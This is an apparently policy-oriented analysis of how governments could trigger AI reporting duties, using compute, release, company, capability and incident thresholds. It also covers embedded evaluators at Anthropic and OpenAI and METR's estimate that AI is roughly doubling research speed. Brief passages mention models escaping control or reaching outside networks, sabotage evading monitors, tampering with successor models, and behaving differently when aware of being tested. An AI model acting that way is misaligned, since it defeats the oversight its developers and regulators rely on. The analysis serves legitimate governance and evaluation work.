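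Besides requiring reports, the bill would limit the share of computing that companies use for recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's emergency office would adjust both limits every quarter. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office's powers would depend on findings that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or human control. Such findings would need good data, so the monthly reports could matter even when the office imposed no limits.

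Bonta connects the bill with a lawsuit his office filed in November, which accuses OpenAI of losing control of models in development and failing to disclose this in time. He said OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. Monthly compute reports might not reveal such incidents, which is a reason to combine the reports with the broader incident reporting that the governor's office recommends.

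The different rules would treat the three invented companies as follows. The second row assumes that California keeps its present duties, and the third uses $1 billion as an example:

| Rule | Larkfield | Brightmart | Tindale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No duties | All duties | No duties |
| 10^25 FLOP, with the $500 million revenue test | All duties | All duties | Light duties |
| More than $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
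| The five fastest-moving laboratories | Probably covered | Not covered | Depends on the ranking |

The last row is uncertain because "fastest" could mean several things. Suppose one laboratory's best capability score rises from 170 to 180 in a year, while another's rises from 120 to 145 because it distills stronger models. The second is improving faster but is still far behind. If the ranking used speed alone, a company with the world's best model could drop off the list after a slow year. A ranking by total research computing would be more stable, but it would favor heavy chip use over efficient use, so it would probably leave out Tindale.

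Fixing the number of companies at five is also a problem, because if eight laboratories had equally dangerous models, three would not have to report. The state would also need data on the sixth and seventh companies to know that they were not in the top five. It could collect a short yearly form from perhaps 20 developers, listing their total computing, research spending and best test scores, and require monthly reports only from those at the top. Becker said that the cost of the independent evaluations was still being worked out. That cost will probably affect how many laboratories the final bill can include.

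## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: reports on abilities and research speed

Anthropic and OpenAI already let outside evaluators work in their offices, although no law requires it. In the most important result so far, METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### From launch-day tests to staff on site

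Outside testing used to be tied to model releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the days OpenAI released them. In early 2026, METR tried assessing companies rather than individual releases. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time.

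In September, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Anthropic said it can't publish some safety evidence, such as details of compute and training, but can show it to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the conclusions.

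A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They mainly study alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes most of the terms. Two of the assessors published their own accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

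| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including research speed | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
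| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, its attempts at tasks and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
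| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public version will leave out the internal-only models that release-based rules also miss. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

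None of the four is assigned to measure how capable OpenAI's models are or how fast its research is moving. Even with wider access, they would not necessarily produce a finding like METR's at Anthropic.

### How METR measured research speed

METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's records of the models' performance.

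The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The last column below converts each ratio into months of progress at the old rate:

| Analysis | New rate relative to old | Old-rate progress in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 months |
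| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

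Most of the METR team estimated that progress on tasks with clear instructions and results was about twice as fast as before, after also considering evidence it could not publish. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with other factors more important in late 2025.

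One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, to which METR gave little weight, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

A twelvefold gain for researchers could still produce only a twofold gain in progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why with a simple model in which progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

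Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

rate of finding methods ∝ √(research labor × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of research requires nine times as much research labor. Cotra's range is about four to nine, rising to perhaps ten as the easiest discoveries run out. This roughly agrees with the polls, but the model is very simplified and its inputs are guesses.

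Outsiders can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, because the details could help other developers speed up. METR could identify where the redactions mattered but could not show what they covered. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

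### Why the existing triggers would have missed it

A compute notification describes the training of one model, but METR found an acceleration in progress across many models, and growth in compute does not explain it. Even if Anthropic had reported the exact training compute of every model, an official would still have needed scores for the same models to calculate the acceleration, and evidence from inside the company to judge its cause.

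A release rule would have left out the most informative models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could support a different account, in which ability jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise improved at its usual pace. Adding the recent internal models makes that account hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR could include unreleased models because it knew when each became available to most of Anthropic's employees, and a register of public releases does not contain those dates.

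### How a company threshold works

A capability-based trigger needs a measurable ability, a threshold, and someone to decide whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is crossed only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

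Applying this definition takes judgment. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, but if Anthropic had sustained a faster rate in some earlier period, doubling that rate would require more progress. The policy's wording also does not make clear whether AI alone must double the rate. If progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.8.

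Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative.

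In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Until then, an official with only the public report would have believed that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

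Early that month, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. The word "expect" in the policy allowed this, and it also allows a company to cross the threshold without any single test result that an inspector could repeat.

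A government could turn such a threshold into a reporting trigger by setting its own baseline, benchmarks and notification deadline. It could also require a report when a company's range of estimates includes the threshold, even if the central estimate is lower. That rule would have required Anthropic to report its private August estimate.

### Late, weak and saturated tests

Many outside tests have examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model used inside a company could also tamper with its successor before anyone prepares either for release. METR and Apollo will be able to examine saved versions of models from OpenAI's training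 runs, which should let them see when a behavior first appears.

Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to get its best performance, for example by using a simple scaffold or too few tokens. This is especially likely if a company gives its own agents far more computing than an outsider can afford. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that the difference is about 10,000 times. At Anthropic, METR avoided the cost of running the tests by using the company's scores, but it then depended on how thoroughly the company had tested each model.

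Tests also saturate. Once several models get nearly full marks, a test can't show which of them is better or how much the next one improves. *wunan's shortform* quotes a complaint that an Anthropic model's safety documentation described all its AI research tests as close to saturation. Anthropic also reported that the median estimate among its heaviest users of AI was that it had doubled their productivity. wunan doubts such figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

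Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had similar problems. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied on unpublished research tests, signs of acceleration in internal data and a staff survey. METR (2026) criticized the original report because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A reporting rule that accepted the company's conclusion and did not require the survey data would not have revealed these faults.

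An index can stay useful for longer than a single test if researchers keep adding harder tasks, but they have to decide how much harder the new tasks are. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 largely because different assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well. If the legal threshold were 2, a company could choose the assumption that kept it below the threshold. To prevent this, the law would have to fix the method in advance or have someone other than the company choose it.

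Models may also recognize a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Apollo and OpenAI found in joint research that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or supervised. Transluce will be able to read the models' raw reasoning, but this will show that a model suspects a test only if the model writes that down. Apollo will examine records of ordinary internal use for attempts to undermine safeguards, and these records provide a useful comparison with behavior in tests.

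### Three measures instead of one

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that pretraining loss alone misses the gains from reinforcement learning. He then proposed in December that companies track three measures together: overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

An index of overall ability would detect improvements from any training method, as long as its tests covered them. It would have distinguished the three Claude Sonnet models that had equal losses but different scores. A rule could require a report when an unreleased model scored a set number of points above the last reported one, regardless of its training compute. The index would still depend on good testing, and a general score could hide a large gain in one dangerous field.

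Evasion of monitoring needs a separate measure because two models with the same overall ability could differ in how well they hide what they are doing. Suppose a company's monitoring software catches 99% of one model's sabotage attempts and 90% of the next model's. The share that escapes detection rises from 1% to 10%, even if the models score equally on science and programming. An official who learned of this could ask for better monitoring before the company gave the second model more freedom. The result would apply only to the monitoring system and the kinds of sabotage the company had tested.

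The third measure concerns how soon the next models will arrive. If the pace of progress doubles, a quarterly report covers as much improvement as a half-yearly report used to, and a government could respond by asking for more frequent reports. This measure also gives some warning before a more capable model exists, whereas the other two describe models that developers have already trained. But it is the hardest to calculate, as METR's work shows, and it requires access to staff and data as well as test scores.

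Kaplan's plan includes sharing data with OpenAI and others. This would help companies compare their progress, but a government would need its own right to the data, preferably including the test conditions and the uncertainty in the results.

### What governments receive

Government agencies also test models before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the US and UK AI safety institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. The institutes are now called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). By April 2026, the newsletter Transformer had called government testing broken in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

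These agencies can thus learn about a model before the public does, but early testing for a launch would not reveal a research model that the company never planned to release. The present arrangements differ mainly in whether the company can refuse:

| Arrangement | What a government receives | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the US and UK institutes | Access to models the company submits | Yes |
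| US Executive Order 14409 | 30 days with a model before other trusted partners | Yes |
| METR's work at Anthropic | The published report, with redactions | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the company's own assessments of internal use | Not if it is a large frontier developer |
| EU AI Act | Information and access for evaluation on demand | Not if the Act applies to the model |

METR also works with AISI, belongs to the US institute's consortium and advises the European AI Office. These connections help the agencies learn how to test models, but they do not automatically allow METR to pass on what Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would be one way to obtain the full evidence without publishing it.

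Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and suggests that a law should require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the pace of development. If such a law required companies to give evaluators access, it would remove the most obvious weakness of the present arrangement, which is that access is voluntary.

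### Access that a company can withdraw

In September 2026, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too closely connected to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic with the company's permission. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges thinks rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

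METR's later reports partly answer this criticism. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's August report, disclosed that redactions had removed important evidence, and reached a conclusion that the company had avoided stating. An evaluator that merely wanted to please its host would probably have done none of these things. But the investigation needed Anthropic's permission. The company could decline individual requests during the work and could end the arrangement if a future report threatened its business. Ending it would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but the government would have no replacement source of information.

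OpenAI has even more control over Transluce's work, since it approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused, so readers can notice an important gap in access, but they won't learn what the refused access would have shown.

A law could require the company to keep evaluators on site and send their unredacted findings to a regulator under confidentiality rules. It could also let the regulator choose the evaluators and prevent the company from dismissing them over an unfavorable report. Staffing would remain a problem. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Many people with that expertise already work for AI companies or have close ties to them, so a government agency would probably have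 to recruit mostly from the same group.

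## How the designs hold up if transformative AI comes soon or late

A law that put evaluators inside AI companies would take time to pass and more time to staff, and nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. The term usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it arrives before about 2030, governments will depend mostly on rules already in force or quick to adopt. If it arrives later, the rules will have to remain effective through many more changes in how developers make models capable.

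The table compares fairly good versions of the six kinds of trigger against the five ways capability can grow without a report. In these versions, company reports and capability tests cover unreleased models, and incident reports cover break-ins that hurt nobody. "Partly seen" means officials would get some sign of the gain but could not judge its size, or would see it only in some cases.

| Trigger | Post-training | More inference compute | Teams of agents | Distillation | Internal use |
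|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Partly seen: the operations count, but three Claude Sonnet versions could mean one notice | Missed: a long hacking task takes a millionth of 10^25 FLOP | Missed: 10,000 agents add nothing to the training total | Missed: making and using R1's examples took under a thousandth of 10^25 FLOP | Partly seen: early notice in the EU, but lawyers dispute the law's reach |
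| Release | Partly seen: new products appear, upgrades rarely do | Missed: budgets change after filing | Partly seen: public agents, but not OpenAI's 10,000 | Seen: in China, a public chatbot must file however small its model | Missed: China exempts it |
| Cluster | Partly seen: the chips, not their purpose | Partly seen: the same chips also train models | Partly seen: under 0.4% of OpenAI's chip-hours | Missed: R1's examples took only 5,000 GPU-hours | Partly seen: the chips, not the models |
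| Company | Seen: reports cover the best models | Partly seen: customers set their own budgets | Partly seen: OpenAI's agents, not those of small builders | Partly seen: students of large firms only | Seen: reports include unreleased models |
| Capability | Seen: o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o | Partly seen: a 2-hour horizon became 14 hours with more tokens | Partly seen: one model scored 38% or 62%, depending on the scaffold | Partly seen: someone has to test small models | Seen: METR's estimate used unreleased models |
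| Incident | Missed: a better model causes no incident by itself | Missed until someone misuses it | Partly seen: the Hugging Face breach, after the fact | Missed: copying causes no break-in | Partly seen: the Hugging Face breach, after the fact |

The designs differ most in how they handle models used only inside the company that built them. A release trigger misses these models completely, and a compute notice reveals little about what they can do, but company reports and capability tests can both provide information about them. A release trigger works better than a company-based trigger when a start-up distills a strong model. The start-up may be far too small for the company-based trigger, but it has to release a product to earn money from customers. Using both triggers would therefore cover the largest gap in each.

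No design fully covers inference compute or teams of agents, because the customer often decides how much compute to use and how many agents to run. For gains from these sources, the contents of a report matter more than what triggers it. Reporting a model's scores at several token budgets and in several scaffolds would help officials under any of the designs.

Cluster reporting gives some information in four of the five columns, but never enough to identify a gain. It can also understate growth, because a register of chips would show only the increase in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times.

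### If it comes before 2030

Hashim and colleagues reported on 20 November that some people think AI able to train its own more powerful successor could arrive as soon as the following summer. They cited METR's findings at Anthropic and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

One reason to expect transformative AI late is that power, chips and money are limited. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment in the largest training run triples each year until 2030 and then grows by only 20% a year. If AI is not transformative by then, progress that depends on bigger training runs could slow considerably.

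Under the early dates, a lot of AI progress happens during ordinary legal delays. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic now makes as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in 23. If California changed its definitions in 2027 and the change took effect in January 2028, Anthropic would have made about two years of progress at the old rate since December 2026. The state's new registry of AI auditors need not be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. By then, Anthropic would have made about four years of progress at the old rate.

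Duties already in force avoid this delay. The EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer, and California's large frontier developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from internal use. Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act, still a bill in Congress, would add a category of catastrophic risk for self-improving AI.

If transformative AI comes soon, broad definitions matter because legislatures will not have time to amend narrow ones. The EU's class of systemic-risk models includes any model that matches the most advanced ones, even if it does so by an unknown method. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident lists specific outcomes, and California concluded that the Hugging Face breach was not among them. But companies can dispute what broad wording means, and a court may take years to decide. Broad wording therefore helps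 in the short run only if officials can obtain information while the dispute continues.

Periodic reports have a similar advantage. If a laboratory makes a breakthrough in January, a quarterly report should describe it by the end of March, whatever method the laboratory used, and even if the new model causes no incident and never goes on sale.

Executive orders also let governments act quickly, but a new president can revoke them just as quickly. The US Commerce Department surveyed developers within three months of Executive Order 14110, which lasted less than 15 months. California's governor received recommendations in November, about two months after the September order that Kuang described, but the recommendations do not require any company to report.

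Ziosi and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench poor rules, while one that waits may leave society exposed. Reporting duties let a government act early with relatively little harm, since an unnecessary report wastes some staff time but does not stop anyone from building anything. SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for later laws.

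Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government limiting AI development start with the simplest rule and move to better but more difficult ones as it builds the capacity to run them. The same sequence would suit reporting. The simplest reporting rule might be a short quarterly form on which each leading company lists its best internal models, those models' scores, and the company's total compute.

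### If it comes later: how a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed compute threshold gets worse with age. If better methods make training g times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

and it falls to a tenth after log 10 / log g years. With g = 3, that takes about 2.1 years. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would need 10^25 by early 2029 and 10^24 by early 2031. California's threshold would then miss models with a hundred times less training compute but the same ability.

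The rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. One uses data from 231 language models, and another uses the falling price of open models with a fixed score on science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range from earlier research, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a much wider range.

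| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time until a given ability needs a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 2.3 years (95% range 1.2 to 4.0) |
| Prices of open models | 3.2 times | 2.0 years (90% range 1.2 to 5.3) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| *The Closing Window* | 3 to 60 times | 7 months to 2.1 years |

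The price-based figure describes the cost of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. Direct comparisons of models do not narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked at how much ability rose each year at a fixed training budget and found estimates that differed by a factor of 16.

A legislature could set the threshold to fall each year at the average rate of progress, but progress has been irregular. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains were far smaller for small training runs. A threshold that fell by two thirds every year would be too high after a breakthrough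 of this kind and might be too low in the years between breakthroughs.

Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. If society gets better at defending itself, for example by using AI to fix software flaws, a given AI capability may become less dangerous. Efficiency gains can even be a reason to raise the threshold, because they make capable models affordable for start-ups and universities that would find the reporting duties burdensome.

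Cheaper chips create the same burden without making any given model more dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore criticize the EU AI Act for telling the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" without explaining why it matters.

### More and more models above the line

Over time, a fixed compute threshold captures many ordinary models while missing capable ones. Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Its median forecast for 2030 is 235, with scenarios from 61 to 528. The scenarios differ mainly in their assumptions about money and competition. The largest cluster costs $30 billion in the lowest scenario and $1 trillion in the highest. The earlier forecast of 81 such models by the end of 2028 is broadly consistent with the median.

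These counts are too low in some ways. They leave out unannounced models, and they treat a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as a single model. Epoch AI also includes only models notable for their cost, performance or influence. At 10^23 FLOP, far below the frontier, it knew of at least 324 models but considered 156 of them notable.

Even the number of existing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 public models above that threshold and another 22 that it could not confidently place below it.

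The forecasts could also be too high, because they predate Anthropic's disclosure and assume that frontier training runs keep growing. If other companies also reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, California's list will be shorter than expected and will leave out some of the best models, a sign that the threshold is failing.

If both trends continue at their middle rates, regulators would have more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP to deal with by the start of 2030, many of them no longer remarkable. By then, training a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 would take only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

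At some point compute may stop being a useful trigger. *The Closing Window* describes an extreme case in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.3 × 10^22 by early 2035. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about that many operations in a year. Cluster reporting would miss such models too, and a list of large companies would leave out most of the people able to build them.

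Release and capability triggers hold up better over time than compute thresholds because they don't depend on how much compute it takes to train a model, though capability tests need constant updating. A revenue threshold also becomes outdated as the industry grows, but legislators can at least see this happening in companies' published accounts.

### Ways to update a threshold

Lawmakers can choose between several ways of keeping a threshold current:

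| Method | How quickly it can act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the threshold to the largest training run | As soon as the largest run changes | One company's run changes who else has to report |
| EU delegated act | At least three months after the Commission adopts it, plus drafting | Companies lobby the Commission, or politicians block the change |
| Yearly recommendation to a legislature | One to two years | Legislators ignore the recommendation |
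| Agency rulemaking | Months to more than a year | The agency chooses whom it regulates |
| Expiry date | On the date in the law | Legislators fail to agree, and reporting stops |

Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that stays at a tenth of the training compute used by the most compute-intensive model. This would cover few models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would exceed the threshold. But the threshold would rise with the largest training runs, even as more efficient methods gave regulators a reason to lower it. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the recent trend reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the threshold rises 25-fold in two years. If efficiency also triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls ninefold over the same period. A threshold that started at the right level would then be 225 times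 too high for that ability.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would also be unpredictable. Vladimir Nesov estimates that Anthropic's next large model may take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If that became the largest run, the threshold would be 1.5 × 10^26, and a rival with an excellent model at 10^26 would not have to report it. Publishing the threshold would also reveal the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by keeping a fixed threshold and using the relative one only to cover additional models below it.

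The European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Article 97 of the AI Act gives the European Parliament and the Council of member states three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A reasonable guess for the whole process, including drafting, is six months to a year. That is fast enough to keep up with a threefold yearly gain if the Commission notices the problem promptly.

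California is slower. Its Department of Technology must make recommendations every January, and the California Agency Reports website lists no end date for this duty. If a new training method appeared just after the January 2027 report, the department might not address it until January 2028, and a bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2029. In those two years, the compute needed for a given ability could fall by a factor of nine. Legislators can act before the department reports, but they can also do nothing. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warned that the thresholds may not keep pace with training techniques.

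Agency rulemaking can be faster in principle. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with a board's approval, according to the California Legislature. But the federal Commerce Department took more than ten months just to publish its draft reporting rule.

An agency with the power to move the threshold could also misuse it, for example by setting it just below the compute used to train a model from a company that had criticized the government. Lifland and colleagues consider limits based on risk assessments ideal if done well, but less robust to government malice or incompetence because they are subjective. A legislature could reduce the danger by letting the agency move the threshold only within a set range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and requiring it to publish its reasons.

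Senator Becker's bill for the five fastest-moving laboratories would adapt most quickly, because the state would adjust its compute limits every quarter, according to Focal News. Quarterly changes may be reasonable when progress is rapid, but a company can't plan a reporting system well if the rules might start or stop covering it every few months. The state could fix the list of covered companies for a year and change only the reporting questions more often.

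Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a rule, which addresses the worry about entrenching bad early choices. But if the whole rule expires, a deadlocked legislature would end reporting, perhaps just as models became most dangerous. A safer version would apply the expiry date only to the threshold. For example, California's threshold could drop from 10^26 to 10^25 in two years unless the legislature votes otherwise, so that inaction would lead to more information.

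### Several triggers joined by "or"

A rule could require a report from any developer that meets at least one of several tests, so that staying below one threshold would not be enough to avoid reporting. Most of SB 53's duties instead apply only to developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds.

The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure filed with the state's Attorney General, shows how long such a list can become. Its size tests include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, training above 10^26 FLOP or an adjusted threshold, and more than 500 AI employees. But the Legislative Analyst's Office says a company would also need to control a system above a capability threshold set by a new commission. The definition could not have covered any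 company until the commission set that threshold.

Adding triggers helps only if they miss different models. Suppose one trigger misses 30% of important models and another misses 20%. Together they would miss 6% if their failures were unrelated, but 20% if every model that escaped the second also escaped the first. Compute thresholds and cluster reporting tend to miss the same models, because an efficient developer can stay below both. Company and release triggers make a better pair, because the first covers a large laboratory's secret model and the second covers a start-up's distilled chatbot.

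Some models could escape almost every reporting rule. If a hypothetical start-up, Tindale, distilled a strong model and used the result only for its own trading or research, the company would be too small for the company trigger, the training would use too little compute to reach the threshold, and the release rule would not apply. A capability test would catch the model only if someone tested it. Otherwise officials would have to wait for an incident or a whistleblower.

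The usual objection to joining tests with "or" is that companies can't easily predict whether the law covers them. This is a serious objection in California, where the review must favor definitions that are simple and that a developer can apply before training. A start-up might have to track its funding, staff, computing and test scores, and could become a covered company because it found a new investor. Each test also brings in some harmless firms. If "or" replaced "and" between SB 53's two tests, revenue alone would be enough, and the law could cover a large retailer that had never trained a model.

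Careful drafting can meet much of the objection. Each test should be a sign of serious AI development on its own, so a test could use AI research spending but not total revenue. Companies could check the financial tests once a year using the previous year's accounts, and estimate compute before each large run. Capability is harder to predict, so a developer whose model unexpectedly passed a capability test could have 30 days to file. Heim and Koessler similarly keep capability tests out of their first filter.

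The duties triggered by meeting a test matter as much as the number of tests. Start-ups would have good reason to oppose a long list if meeting any one test brought audits, safety frameworks and fines. If the only duty were to fill in a two-page form, a company included by mistake would lose only a few hours, and officials could use the form to decide whether to ask for more.
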